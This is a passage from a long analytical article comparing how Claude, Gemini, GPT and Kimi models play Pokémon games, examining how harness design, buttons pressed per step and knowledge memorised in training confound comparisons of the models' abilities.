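Over the same period, he removed the critic, the hints that helped Claude interpret the graphics, much of the prompt's general advice, and the limits on memory files and button presses.

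The last item shows why these changes are hard to add up. Hershey had limited the number of buttons per step to prevent mistakes, so removing the limit took away a safeguard. Viewers, however, counted the removal as one of Opus 4.7's main advantages over earlier models.

The changes for Opus 4.5 made the Rocket Hideout easier, though far from trivial. One of them may also have misled the model. The harness now marked spin tiles the same way as obstructions, and Opus 4.5 lost 9,000 steps at a spot where it had to walk onto a spin tile. Nobody has tested this, and Opus 4.5 had often overlooked things near a goal when no such marking was involved, such as the tree outside the gym.

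The zoom tool probably mattered less than its timing suggests. Hershey added it after two models had failed to use the switches in Victory Road, but Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it. Zooming did help in the Rocket Hideout, where it let Opus 4.7 tell which way the arrows pointed.

The stored screenshots helped at least once. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 walked past the healing centre because its roof is blue, the colour of shop roofs in later games. When it then found the real shop, it checked a saved screenshot and worked out that the first building must have been the healing centre. Such help saves a detour, but *A Year Late* says it probably didn't determine the run's outcome.

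Removing help is consistent with Hershey's earlier habit of deleting instructions when a new model no longer needed them. In an example Anthropic gives from another agent, Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early when it detected that its context was nearly full, so the developers had the harness clear the context. Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, and the resets became a needless burden. The Pokémon critic may have been a similar case, since it had sometimes endorsed Claude's errors. If so, removing it might even have helped Opus 4.7.

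### How longer button sequences change the count

A step can contain several button presses, so the number of steps depends both on how directly Claude plays and on how much it does per step:

steps = total button presses ÷ average presses per step

In a hypothetical example, two models go through the same cave. The first needs 1,200 button presses and makes three per step, so it takes 400 steps. The second gets lost more often and needs 1,500 presses, but its harness lets it make ten per step, so it takes 150 steps. The second model uses over 60% fewer steps even though it takes a longer route.

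Something like this may have happened with Opus 4.7. A commenter under *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* thought it had probably progressed more slowly than Opus 4.6 per button press, but nobody has published the button-press totals that would settle this. A chart that plots all the Claude models' progress by steps can make Opus 4.7 look faster than it was. Because the lines on such a chart only ever rise, it also hides the order in which Opus 4.7 reached milestones as it moved back and forth between dungeons.

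The longer sequences also save context. In Victory Road, wild Pokémon constantly interrupt the player, and running away takes several presses of A. When each press needed its own step, these battles filled Claude's history with screenshots unrelated to the boulders. Another commenter who had followed the run thought the longer sequences helped more than the zoom tool, though they found it hard to estimate exactly how much they mattered.

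Fewer steps also mean fewer summaries. If the harness summarised every 30 steps, as it did in early 2025, the invented 400-step crossing would need 13 summaries and the 150-step crossing would need five. If a plan had a 90% chance of surviving each summary, the same invented figure as in the earlier example, it would last through the longer crossing 25% of the time and the shorter one 59% of the time. Opus 4.7 may therefore have looked more coherent partly because its plans had to survive fewer summaries.

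Opus 4.6 might not have finished with the same freedom. The model gets no new screenshot during a long sequence of button presses, so if the first press goes wrong, the rest may too. Older models might have made more mistakes per step. Hershey presumably lifted the limit because he thought Opus 4.7 could handle it, in which case part of the benefit comes from the model.

### The move that Opus 4.7 threw away

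Dig takes the character out of a cave and back to where it entered. Human players find it convenient, but it had been a persistent problem for Claude. For example, 3.7 Sonnet kept digging itself back to the start of Mt. Moon. In Victory Road, leaving the cave apparently also resets the boulder puzzles, so an earlier Claude that became confused could dig its way out and lose hours of work.

Opus 4.7 never had this option because its team was already full when it found the TM that teaches Dig, and none of its six Pokémon could learn the move. It later threw the TM away to make room in its bag. One viewer considered this a lucky break. Another agreed that it was a coincidence but doubted that Dig would have ended the run. Opus 4.7 had good notes on the boulder puzzles and quite efficiently solved each one several more times, even though it didn't need to. Dig would have wasted its time, but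 it could have recovered.

The second viewer has the better argument, because it rests on something Opus 4.7 did in the same cave. It was probably luck that no Pokémon on the team could learn Dig. Throwing away the TM may have been less accidental, since Opus 4.6 had already written itself a note to discard TMs it didn't need.

Still, the absence of Dig makes the comparison with Opus 4.6 less reliable. Opus 4.6 had been making some progress on the puzzles, and viewers worried that it would undo its work before it finished. Without Dig, it might have got further, but it would still have had to recognise the later switches, which it did only occasionally.

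### Without a rerun of the older models

Two readers of *A Year Late* asked whether anyone had tried the older models in the new harness. Nobody seems to have done so. The reply was that a full run takes too long and costs too much, and that nobody knows for certain how the earlier models would do. The most useful missing run is Opus 4.6 in Opus 4.7's harness. It could start from a saved game at the entrance to Victory Road, which would take much less time than a full playthrough.

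The best evidence that the model improved comes from comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, because the accounts describe no important change to the harness between them. Opus 4.5 spent about 162,000 steps in Silph Co. and Cinnabar Mansion. Opus 4.6 got through both, and everything else before Victory Road, in about 30,000 steps. Each model had only one run, and Opus 4.5 might have picked up the Card Key weeks earlier with better luck. But it would have had to be very unlucky in two separate buildings for luck to explain the whole gap.

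Opus 4.5's advance over its predecessors is also fairly good evidence. The changes to spin tiles helped it in the Rocket Hideout, but they can't explain how it crossed Mt. Moon so quickly or eventually found the tree at the fourth gym.

There is good evidence that Opus 4.7 could reliably recognise the switches and work towards them, which its predecessors could hardly do. It did this without the critic and without much of the advice that earlier models had received. It is less clear how much of its greater speed came from the model itself, since the longer button sequences and the absence of Dig probably both helped.

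These comparisons wouldn't isolate coherence even with an identical harness, because the models also differ in what they know about the game. A model that knows the order of events needs fewer notes to stay on course. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* reports that later Claude models knew about the tree on the road east from Cerulean City. They also remembered roughly where dungeon exits were and that a key was on the fifth floor of Silph Co. (The article calls it the Secret Key, but that one is in Cinnabar Mansion, so it must mean the Card Key.)

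One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 specifically on Pokémon after all the publicity. Another replied that Anthropic would have done so earlier, and that the improvement was gradual, as before. Opus 4.7 mistook the locked doors of Silph Co. for conveyor belts and left Rock Tunnel to fetch a light it didn't need, which a model trained specifically on the game would be unlikely to do. However, each new model's general training data may contain more about the game, including accounts of where earlier Claudes got stuck.

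## Later Gemini and GPT runs

Nobody seems to have rerun an older Claude in Opus 4.7's harness, but two other streams came closer to such a test. GPT Plays Pokémon had two successive OpenAI models play Pokémon Red, and Joel Zhang raced two versions of Gemini in one harness. Zhang also removed much of the help he had given Gemini on Pokémon Blue and let the model write its own tools instead.

### o3 and GPT-5 on Pokémon Red

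By the end of May 2025, o3 was playing Red live on Twitch, as Kicevski (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 Model Tackles Pokémon Red Live on Twitch, Sharing Every Move*. It finished after 18,184 steps, or a little over 15 days. GPT-5 finished the same game that August in 6,470 steps, or about seven days, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. GPT-5 took 64% fewer steps than o3, but the time fell by only about half.

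These were evidently turns of the model, though TechRadar took them to be steps the character walked. GPT-5 took 6,470 of them in seven days, an average of about 93 seconds each, which is too long for a single step. o3's turns averaged about 71 seconds. GPT-5 may have reasoned for longer before each reply or pressed more buttons per turn, but nobody seems to have published the button totals.

The choice of unit matters even more when comparing GPT-5 with Gemini. GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's second run on Blue by a factor of 5.7 in steps, but only 2.4 in hours.

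*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten et al.) describes an early version of the GPT stream's harness. The model received the screenshot, its location, its team's condition, its money and the tile colours. It had a goal tracker, a notepad and a "self-built" minimap, but no pathfinder. This put the harness somewhere between the Claude and Gemini harnesses of the time.

It is unclear whether the developer changed any of this between o3 and GPT-5. TweakTown's *ChatGPT-5 just beat Pokémon Red in record time for an AI* attributes the improvement to fewer hallucinations, better spatial skills and better planning. All three are plausible, but two playthroughs aren't enough to separate their effects from one another or from those of a change in the harness.

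Even a small change to the harness could have made a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 13.3% in a harness that discarded its private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest messages. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history. The result shows that a setting few viewers would notice can matter as much as a new model, but it isn't evidence that the Pokémon harness changed, because the test used different games and a different measure.

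GPT-5 also simplified the game it won by training one Pokémon to a very high level and neglecting the other five. That avoids much of the planning that a balanced team requires, so the run is weaker evidence about planning than its speed suggests. The end of the run was still slow. FinalBoss' *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Speedruns Pokémon* puts GPT-5 in Victory Road, with all eight badges, at step 3,985. GPT-5 spent the remaining 2,485 steps, 38% of the run, on that cave and the last five battles.

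### Gemini makes its own helpers on Yellow Legacy

After Blue, Zhang had Gemini play Pokémon Yellow Legacy, a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow, on hard mode. Gemini beat the Elite Four in August 2025. *Continual Harness*, by Karten, Zhang and colleagues, reports that from this game onward Zhang replaced the pathfinder and the boulder puzzle strategist with general tools. Gemini could define agents, which were other instances of the model with prompts Gemini had written. It could also run code, edit a notepad and create custom tools, small programs it could call again later.

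Zhang still gave Gemini plenty of information. *The PokeAgent Challenge* lists object positions, tile properties and which tiles the character could walk on. It also lists a pathfinder agent alongside the tools Gemini made, so Zhang may have kept the old pathfinder for a while, or Gemini may have made a replacement.

Gemini kept editing its helpers throughout the run, mostly a few that handled navigation and battles. The best documented is an agent that advised it in battle. At turn 138,119, during the Elite Four phase, the agent's prompt was a long chain of checks, each able to veto a move that seemed too dangerous. Fewer than 1,000 turns later, Gemini had replaced it with a much shorter version. Gemini then lengthened the prompt again, adding rules for reading the text on the screen and predicting the opponent's next move. By turn 156,631, it had reorganised the prompt around a master agent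 that passed decisions to five named checks.

Meanwhile, Gemini kept losing. The paper counts 18 to 20 attempts at each member of the Elite Four and four at the champion. (The totals must be approximate, because they include more attempts at the second member than at the first, whom the player has to beat to get there.)

It is hard to tell whether this rewriting helped. The paper's charts measure how complicated the prompt was, and the paper treats the eventual win as evidence of its quality. But a player who tries that many times may also win through luck or a stronger team. The run took more than 160,000 turns, but the game was also harder than Blue, so the run's length can't show what Gemini lost when Zhang took the old helpers away.

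### A tool that never ran

On 29 August, Gemini got stuck for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, because of a tool it had made. It was trying to use Fly to reach the Power Plant. It kept overshooting in the menu where the player picks a Pokémon, so it deleted an older tool and wrote a new one, fly_menu_navigator, to work out the right button and press it automatically. It also wrote itself a note to trust the tool's output.

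The harness would run such a tool only if the word "tool" appeared in the reply's list of buttons. Gemini reasoned that it needed to scroll down, so it put "Down" in the list. The harness pressed Down without running the tool. Gemini concluded that the tool had run and recommended Down, and it sent the same reply 842 times.

The plan couldn't work because the character can't fly to the Power Plant. Gemini identified this problem when the cursor returned to Lavender Town, where it had started. The menu has only about a dozen towns, so if the presses registered, the cursor had already cycled through them many times. While repeating the mistake, Gemini went through a checklist of possible errors and wrote "I am mindful of confirmation bias".

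As with Claude's blackout strategy, a written instruction had made a false belief harder to drop. Because the model could write programs as well as notes, it could store errors in either. Karten and colleagues also found that Gemini made most of its new tools within 50 to 200 turns of meeting an obstacle. After 500 turns without progress, it stopped making tools and repeated itself, although it still needed a new approach.

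### Two Gemini models on Pokémon Crystal

Pokémon Crystal, released in 2000, is much longer than Red or Blue. The player wins eight badges in the Johto region, beats the Elite Four and the champion, and then wins eight more badges in Kanto, the setting of the first games. The last opponent is a hidden trainer named Red.

In November 2025, Zhang published his first impressions of Gemini 3 Pro in his harness. The next day he started a race between it and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with both models playing the same game in the same harness. He describes the race in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. The figures below come from a summary of that post, Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*.

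| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | beat Red, with 16 badges | 4 badges |
| Time to finish | 17 days | 69 days (projected) |
| Tokens to finish | 1.88 billion | over 15 billion (projected) |

Diakov also says that Gemini 3 Pro beat Red in 24,178 turns and that 2.5 Pro finished in 42,108. The second figure can't be for a completed game if 2.5 Pro had only four badges. It may be the number of turns 2.5 Pro had taken when Zhang made his chart.

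The summary describes Gemini 3 Pro as at least twice as fast and perhaps eight times as fast. The larger number seems to be the ratio of tokens, and it is an estimate projected from the first quarter of the badges to the whole game. On the early milestones that both models reached in the race, Karten and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about half the turns and 60% fewer tokens.

The projection also depends heavily on one building, the Olivine Lighthouse, where the way forward is to drop through a pit in the floor. Gemini 3 Pro at first considered the pits dangerous and tried every safer option before stepping into one. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept cycling through wrong assumptions and spent 16,403 turns before it won its fourth badge, about two thirds as many as Gemini 3 Pro needed for the entire game. With better luck, 2.5 Pro might have fallen into a pit much sooner. But the Claude runs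 had many similar stalls, and the newer models escaped those faster too, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to luck.

Gemini 3 Pro also made better use of the screen. In the eighth gym, the player has to push boulders down holes, and the text from the game's memory didn't show which ones had fallen. Gemini 3 Pro was stuck in a loop there until it checked the screenshot. It also estimated opponents' health from the picture, since the harness didn't supply it. In battles it calculated the damage each move would do, including the effect of weather, while 2.5 Pro spent too long training. Gemini 3 Pro's last fight, against Red, took seven hours and followed a multi-stage plan it named "Operation Zombie Phoenix". According to Quantum Zeitgeist, Gemini 3 Pro never lost a battle. *Continual Harness* makes a narrower and safer claim in one place, that it lost none at the end of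 the game.

### What the race held fixed

The two models started with the same harness, but each could add to it, so their harnesses soon differed. Gemini 3 Pro's most useful addition was probably press_sequence, a custom tool it wrote to enter a whole sequence of buttons. The harness forbade complex button sequences in one turn, which made tasks such as renaming a Pokémon tedious, but it allowed custom tools to press buttons automatically.

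Gemini 3 Pro built this tool without being told to, which counts in the model's favour. The tool also lowers the turn count, as longer button sequences did for Opus 4.7, so it may account for some of Gemini 3 Pro's lead.

Turns are a more reliable comparison than hours. Google's servers were often overloaded for Gemini 3 Pro, and it lost long periods to this that 2.5 Pro mostly didn't, so the hours understate Gemini 3 Pro's lead.

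Gemini 3 Pro lost hours because it assumed that the in-game radio tuned with left and right rather than up and down. It often called its tools with missing or wrong parameters, though it usually noticed. It tended to finish one task before starting another. Even after deciding to reorder its team, it often waited until it was already in a battle to do so.

Zhang may have been partly responsible for Gemini's longest delay, at a switch puzzle under Goldenrod City. The switches open and close shutters, and the player has to find the right order. Gemini wrote a truth table in its notepad, listing which shutters each combination of switches opened. This method was sensible, but the puzzle still took days because Gemini had skipped a conversation with a defeated trainer who gives a hint.

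The system prompt told both models to rely on what they observed rather than what they remembered from training. *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, a discussion started by alphabetting, quotes Zhang, who checked the effect of this instruction. When he asked the model outside the game about the shutters, it gave the right solution significantly more often than not. The instruction had apparently kept it from using an answer it knew.

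Some readers replied that the model might only be acting as if it didn't know the solution. One suggested changing the solution in the game file, so that a remembered answer would fail. This would be a good test, and it would also address another suspicion in the thread, that Google had trained Gemini 3 Pro on accounts of where 2.5 Pro went wrong. But those accounts would have been mostly about Blue and Yellow Legacy, and couldn't have covered a pit in a lighthouse in Crystal.

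Another reader objected, correctly, that one run per model is weak evidence. The cost explains why Zhang didn't do more. A commenter in alphabetting's thread estimated $22,560 for Gemini 3 Pro's run by pricing every token as output. Most were probably cheaper input tokens, but ten runs of each model would still be expensive. Even with one run each, this is a much better comparison than Claude against Gemini in 2025, and it supports the view that Gemini 3 Pro was the stronger player in this harness.

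The Crystal runs are a poor basis for ranking Gemini against GPT, because their harnesses differed and Gemini's hours include delays from overloaded servers. GPT-5.1 finished the game in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, with a fairly simple harness that included a minimap. Gemini 3 Pro took 2.6 times as many turns and, by one count, 424.5 hours. Viewers who asked for a fair test learned that the developers of the three main streams each get free tokens only for their own company's models. Outsiders could now try such a test, since Karten and colleagues have published Zhang's harness with their own code. The developer Clad3815 has also published an agent, listed in a directory as MeshKore's *gpt-play-pokemon-firered* (2026), that plays FireRed with OpenAI's models.

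### Blue again, with less help

In early 2026, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue with much less help than in its first two runs. According to the notes on the stream, Zhang had removed the minimap, the ready-made agents for pathfinding and boulder puzzles, and the precomputed data on which tiles were walkable. Gemini could still write Python scripts to find its way.

A route-finding script needs a grid of open and blocked tiles to search. Without the precomputed data, Gemini presumably had to fill in that grid itself, from screenshots and from bumping into things, and the script only searched it. If Gemini misread a wall as a path, a correct search could still return a route through the wall.

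Some long-time followers of the Claude stream consider this harness comparable to the one in which Opus 4.7 later finished Red, though they add that opinions may differ on whether the Python scripts were reasonable. The two harnesses did give roughly the same amount of help overall, but in different ways. Claude's still marked the walkable tiles and had a navigator for the visible screen. Gemini's had neither, but it let the model run programs, which Claude's did not. Each model may also have lacked the help it needed least. The same followers thought Claude's vision in 2026 had only just reached the level of Gemini's a year earlier, so Gemini could probably manage without marked tiles better than Claude could.

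The run shows that Gemini no longer needed a map drawn by the harness to finish the game. But Gemini could now also run code, so we can't tell from this run how much of the change since 2025 came from better models.

This may also be the run behind a report in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that Gemini 3 Pro completed a game, which the paper doesn't name, in 173 hours. Crystal is the only game that the paper's own list credits to that model, but the Crystal race took 17 days, or more than 400 hours, so the figure could fit only if it left out more than half of that time as downtime. Blue is shorter, and the paper mentions the 173 hours alongside Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road in Red, which is nearly the same game as Blue. Blue is therefore the better guess, though no published account seems to confirm it or to say which version of Gemini played the reduced-help run.

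### Pathfinders that the model wrote

In the 2025 Blue runs, the pathfinder was clearly part of the harness because Zhang decided to add it. In the later runs, Gemini made that decision itself, so it is harder to say whether the pathfinder belongs to the model or the harness.

There is a good case for crediting the model with a working pathfinder. Gemini has to detect that it keeps getting lost, identify a program as a solution, write the program and fix it when it fails. A weaker model with the same permission might never do this, or might end up with something like fly_menu_navigator. Players who draw a map on paper get credit for the map. Similarly, people credit Claude, not Hershey, with the contents of Claude's notes, although Hershey's harness stores them.

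One argument for crediting the harness is that Gemini can use the pathfinding program it wrote only because Zhang allowed it to run code. The program runs outside the model and finds the shortest route exactly and almost instantly, while the 2025 pathfinder had to work through the same search in words. Like any pathfinder, it also makes Gemini look more coherent by getting it out of mazes sooner. Claude could probably have written such a program too, since Anthropic's coding agent wrote much of the Claude harness, but it had no way to run one on the stream. Route search is also a standard programming exercise, so a working pathfinder is better evidence that a model can code than that it can keep track of where it is.

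A fair comparison of two models depends on whether both had the same permission to write and run their own code. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro could both write tools on Crystal, so it is fair to count the tools each made as part of its performance. Gemini could run scripts on Blue but Claude couldn't on Red, so the scripts confound that comparison, even though Gemini wrote all of them.

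## Two extremes in 2026: screenshots alone, and a route supplied

When Gemini writes its own pathfinder, it is hard to separate the model's work from the harness's. The division is much clearer in two other runs from 2026, which are at opposite extremes in how much the harness did. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed, the 2004 remake of Red, from screenshots alone. Jev, a model that can only pick from a list of options, finished Red with a program that found the routes and kept the to-do list.

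### What Anthropic published

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and announced that it "beat FireRed with a minimal, vision-only harness". The company said earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools. According to the caption of a time-lapse video, Fable 5 had no maps, navigation aids or extra game-state information. It apparently managed without the marked tiles, navigator and zoom tool that Opus 4.7 had used on Red a month earlier.

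Anthropic did not publish the harness's code, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts. The video, *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision*, fits the whole game into 52 seconds, too fast to follow any decision. The number of attempts matters most, because if Fable 5 finished on its only try, it can probably do so regularly, whereas one success in twenty tries would suggest that it rarely finishes.

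Fable 5 must have had some help with memory in its "vision-only" FireRed run, since a run of that length needs summaries, notes or both. Anthropic's evidence that Fable 5 uses notes well comes from another game, Slay the Spire, in which the player builds a deck of cards and fights through three acts. Access to files improved Fable 5's results three times as much as it improved those of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. This test compares memory better than the FireRed run does, because it shows each model with and without the files. But a person can finish a run of Slay the Spire in about an hour, so the test gives little evidence about plans that have to last for weeks.

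### A replication as far as the first badge

Qingze Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a test of the claim from July 2026. Of the nine open-source Pokémon harnesses Hu had looked at, only one gave the model screenshots alone. That one had no memory and stopped after 100 turns. So Hu wrote a new harness of about 800 lines, using the design of Hershey's simplified starter version but leaving out everything that Anthropic's caption rules out. The result is only a reasonable guess at what Anthropic used.

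On each turn, Fable 5 received one enlarged screenshot and its own notes. It had one tool for pressing buttons in the game and another for rewriting the notes. A summary replaced its history every 20 turns. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed because that was the copy available.

Fable 5 completed its first errand at turn 278, reached Pewter City at turn 1,381 and won the first badge at turn 1,785, when the run had cost $65.40. The run ended at its 2,000-turn limit with the character on Route 3 and a total cost of $73.50. The slowest stretch was in and around Viridian Forest. Fable 5 had beaten the trainers there by turn 679 but needed another 700 turns to reach Pewter City, and caught a Pikachu on the way.

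This was a good result by earlier standards. Hu compares it with VideoGameBench, where models play from raw screenshots in real time and the best got through less than 1% of Pokémon Crystal. But those models were older, and Hu's harness gave Fable 5 some help. It waited for the picture to stop changing before taking a screenshot, and its prompt included warnings that introductory films loop forever and that a note that the game has frozen is probably wrong.

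The emulator probably stood still while Fable 5 was thinking, as it does on the main streams, although Hu also counts it as a handicap that the game kept running. The session lasted six and three quarter hours, but the game's clock advanced by only about 19 minutes, and according to the prompt, the game moves only when Fable 5 acts. Whether the game keeps running between actions makes little difference in a turn-based game anyway.

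The clock is a bigger problem in Hu's estimate for a full playthrough, which is tens of thousands of turns and a low four-figure sum in dollars. Hu divides the 25 hours a person needs by the 19 minutes on the clock, but that ratio gives about 158,000 turns and $5,800. In a later article, Hu says the stretch of the game that the clock showed as 19 minutes takes a person two and a half to three hours, which would give 17,000 to 20,000 turns and at most about $735 for the full game.

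Neither figure supports Hu's conclusion that finishing the game at this pace is a matter of budget, not capability. Route 3 leads to Mt. Moon, so the run stopped just before the first place where earlier models got stuck. Opus 4.5 also played the early game smoothly, then spent 112,000 steps in Cinnabar Mansion. Hu confirmed that Fable 5 can read the screen, find its way and win battles without the usual aids, but the evidence that it can finish the game is still Anthropic's own run.

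### The parcel in the notes

Hu was ready to publish the run as a plain success, then read all of the model's reasoning. At turn 78, just after choosing Bulbasaur as its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it. It also noted that after the battle it should go north to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel at the shop and bring it back to Professor Oak.

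The game had not yet mentioned a parcel. A shop clerk handed it over 141 turns later, at turn 219. The name can't have come from the screen, so Fable 5 must have learned it in training.

The rest of the log fits this. The screen showed Chinese place names, but Fable 5 wrote "Viridian" 304 times and "Pewter" 210 times, which a literal translation would not have produced. Hu also cites a trainer whom Fable 5 recognised by his opening line about shorts, and whose team it then tried to recall. This is weaker evidence, because the line itself would have been on the screen. (Hu dates it to Route 3 at turn 1,725, but the road to Route 3 opens only after the first badge, so one of the turn numbers must be wrong.)

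Hu's prompt told Fable 5, in capitals, not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon games. Fable 5 partly complied, treating what it remembered as a prediction and continuing only after the rival had picked Charmander on screen. Hu argues that no prompt could have achieved much more, because a model needs knowledge from training even to recognise a dialogue box or a health bar.

That may be too pessimistic about prompts. Zhang's similar instruction seems to have kept Gemini 3 Pro from using a puzzle solution that it could give when asked outside the game. A prompt can evidently change how a model uses its knowledge, but it can't remove that knowledge, and the developer can't reliably check how much of it the model still uses.

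### Why a thinner harness doesn't help with this

The model learned about the game in training, so a developer can delete the map, the coordinates and the navigator without removing that information.

Thinning the harness may make memorised knowledge more important. Suppose two models are looking for Pewter City and only one remembers that it lies north of Viridian Forest. If the harness supplies a complete map, both can read the direction from it. If they have only the current screen, the model that remembers can walk north while the other searches. A bare harness removes the developer's work from the comparison, as Bradshaw wanted, but it doesn't remove what each model has learned about the game. Gemini's better recall may have helped it past the tree outside Cerulean City in 2025.

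To someone watching, memorised knowledge also looks like long-run coherence. The harness replaced Fable 5's history with a summary about 100 times in 2,000 turns. Even if every summary omits a plan the model learned in training, the model can recover it by working out from its position in the story what should happen next.

### A second model, and the instruction about notes

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a vaguer memory than Fable 5. Hu's *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* tested it with the same harness, copy of the game and turn limit. K3 won no badges and ended in Viridian Forest, about where Fable 5 had been at turn 700. Its whole run cost $16.60, much less than Fable 5's, but K3 spent about three quarters as much as Fable 5 had to get that far.

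Hu describes K3's memory of the game as "outline-level" and Fable 5's as "script-level". K3 knew the story but had to find out by trial and error whether the laboratory was north or south. Hu takes the gap between the two runs as a sign that remembering the map has a major effect.

It probably has some effect, but this comparison can't show how much. K3 also predicted that a shop clerk would give it Oak's Parcel, so the most striking evidence from Fable 5's log doesn't distinguish the two models. K3 then lost about 470 turns, nearly a quarter of its run, because of bad notes. It delivered the parcel and wrote that down, but sixteen minutes later it rewrote its notes, left that line out and copied an old goal back in. Once a summary had replaced the record of the delivery, K3 had only the notes to go by, and it walked back to Pallet Town for an errand it had already finished.

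In *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, Hu traces this partly to the harness, whose prompt told K3 to record its location, objective, team and lessons, keep the notes compact, and update them whenever something important changed. K3 therefore rewrote its notes 160 times and could lose a fact each time. Hu replaced the checklist with a limit of about 1,000 tokens and a warning that K3 would forget anything it left out, then ran K3 again the next day.

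| Kimi K3 on FireRed | With the checklist | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites of the notes | 160 | 69 |
| Average length | about 700 characters | about 2,000 characters |
| Total cost | $16.60 | $22.85 |

This time K3 marked the parcel as collected and did not go back for it. It also labelled some claims as verified and others as doubtful. But it noted that certain trees were steps it could climb, called this hard-won knowledge, and then ignored everything on the screen that contradicted it. The new instruction seems to have helped K3 retain true notes without making it any more likely to discard false ones.

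Luck could explain part of this, since there was one run on each side and each began with a different Pokémon. The change in how often K3 rewrote its notes is probably real, because it is large and follows directly from the prompt's wording. A few sentences in the prompt of a very thin harness changed how the model remembered things, so even "minimal" harnesses can differ in ways that matter.

### Fable 5 on other games

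If Fable 5 got through FireRed mainly on memorised knowledge, it should do worse on games it knows less well. Hu's runs on three other games, all Chinese versions, provide evidence on this.

| Game | Turns | How far Fable 5 got | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireRed | 2,000 | first badge at turn 1,785, then Route 3 | $73.50 |
| Crystal | 763 | never got past Route 29 | not published |
| Sapphire | 2,000 | first badge at about turn 1,110, then the second gym | $93.87 |
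| Team Rocket Edition | 2,000 | halfway through the first mission | $113.44 |

Hu presents the Crystal run as a control. Route 29 is the first road in the game, and Fable 5 had to cross it heading west to reach Cherrygrove City. Because the game restarted during the session, Fable 5 made three attempts from the beginning, and all of them failed. It understood that the character can jump down ledges but not up them, tested the gaps one by one and noted each failure. Hu concludes that Fable 5 remembers Crystal only in outline, and that its fluency depends on how detailed its memory is, not on how well it sees.

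The comparison is a poor test of that explanation. In Crystal, Fable 5 knew where to go but couldn't find a way through a line of ledges on Route 29, and knowing the story in detail wouldn't have told it which tile to step on. It also ran into a ledge on Route 1 in FireRed, but it moved along that one until it found the gap. It may have read FireRed's picture better, since that game was made for the Game Boy Advance, which has a larger and more detailed screen than Crystal's Game Boy Color. Or Route 29 may be harder to cross.

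The three failures were also not really independent, because Fable 5's notes carried over from one attempt to the next, and a mistake about the ledges in the first could have spoiled the other two. The session ended when Hu's credit ran out, well short of 2,000 turns. Hu's evidence that Fable 5 remembers Crystal less well comes largely from the same run that the weaker memory is supposed to explain. Asking Fable 5 the same kinds of questions about both games, outside any harness, would have measured its memory separately.

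Fable 5's success in Sapphire, a Game Boy Advance game set in another region, could be due to good recall or to the newer graphics. Hu, in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, found that the model wrote out the route to the first gym in advance and predicted a robbery in the woods before going there, even though it called the game Ruby, the companion version, throughout its notes.

Fable 5 won its first badge in Sapphire with 38% fewer turns than in FireRed. By then Hu had introduced the new instruction about notes and deleted the advice to keep button sequences short. Fable 5 pressed an average of 4.26 buttons per turn in Sapphire, up from 3.34 in FireRed. If those averages also applied before the first badge, it needed about 4,700 presses in Sapphire and 6,000 in FireRed, or only about 21% fewer. Nearly half of the apparent improvement may therefore come from pressing more buttons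 per turn.

### A game with no walkthrough to remember

The last game, Team Rocket Edition, is the most informative. It is a fan-made game in which the player joins the villains of the original. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu chose it because Fable 5's training data probably didn't include a guide to it. It reuses places from FireRed, and the player's base is a warehouse that the hero of FireRed raids. Its graphics are therefore much closer to FireRed's than Crystal's are.

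In 2,000 turns, Fable 5 made progress that Hu estimates would take a human 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. It reported being "blocked" 905 times, up from 264, and wrote 80% more text while working out what to do. It lost a battle to another recruit, wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. Repeats made up 11% of its screenshots, compared with 8% in FireRed, so it didn't go in circles much more than before.

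In Hu's second comparison, Fable 5 finished about 10% of the main story in FireRed and about 1% in the fan-made game. This tenfold gap is mostly due to the length of the fan-made game, which takes a person 60 to 80 hours or more, so the threefold gap in hours of play is the better measure.

Fable 5 lost track of a town it had already visited. At turn 456 it stood in front of the healing centre in the middle of the town, remarked that the building looked like one, and walked on. At turn 1,570 it received a task that would take it to that healing centre and wrote this down correctly, but then went back to its base. Shortly before the run ended, it was still guessing that an unexplored staircase might lead to the town.

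Hu attributes this to difficulty turning pictures into a map, and explicitly rules out memory. But the harness had replaced Fable 5's history more than 50 times between the two moments, so by turn 1,570 its notes were the only possible record of where the building was. A one-line note that the healing centre was in the town centre, with the route from the base, would have been enough. Fable 5 had recognised the building correctly at the time, so the later failure looks at least as much like a failure to record something useful as a failure of spatial understanding. Leaving such details out of its notes was less risky in FireRed, because Fable 5 already knew about the towns and their healing centres.

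This run supports Hu's general view better than Crystal does, but it isn't a clean comparison either. The warehouse is a maze, and Hu admits it is much harder than FireRed's opening, which was designed to teach children the game. Hu says the harness was the same as in July, but had rewritten the instruction about notes since then, so the prompt may have differed too. Fable 5 also had some prior knowledge, since it remembered from FireRed that the warehouse has doors with passwords. Hu later said that Fable 5 owed half its fluency in FireRed to walkthroughs, which is much more exact than the evidence allows.

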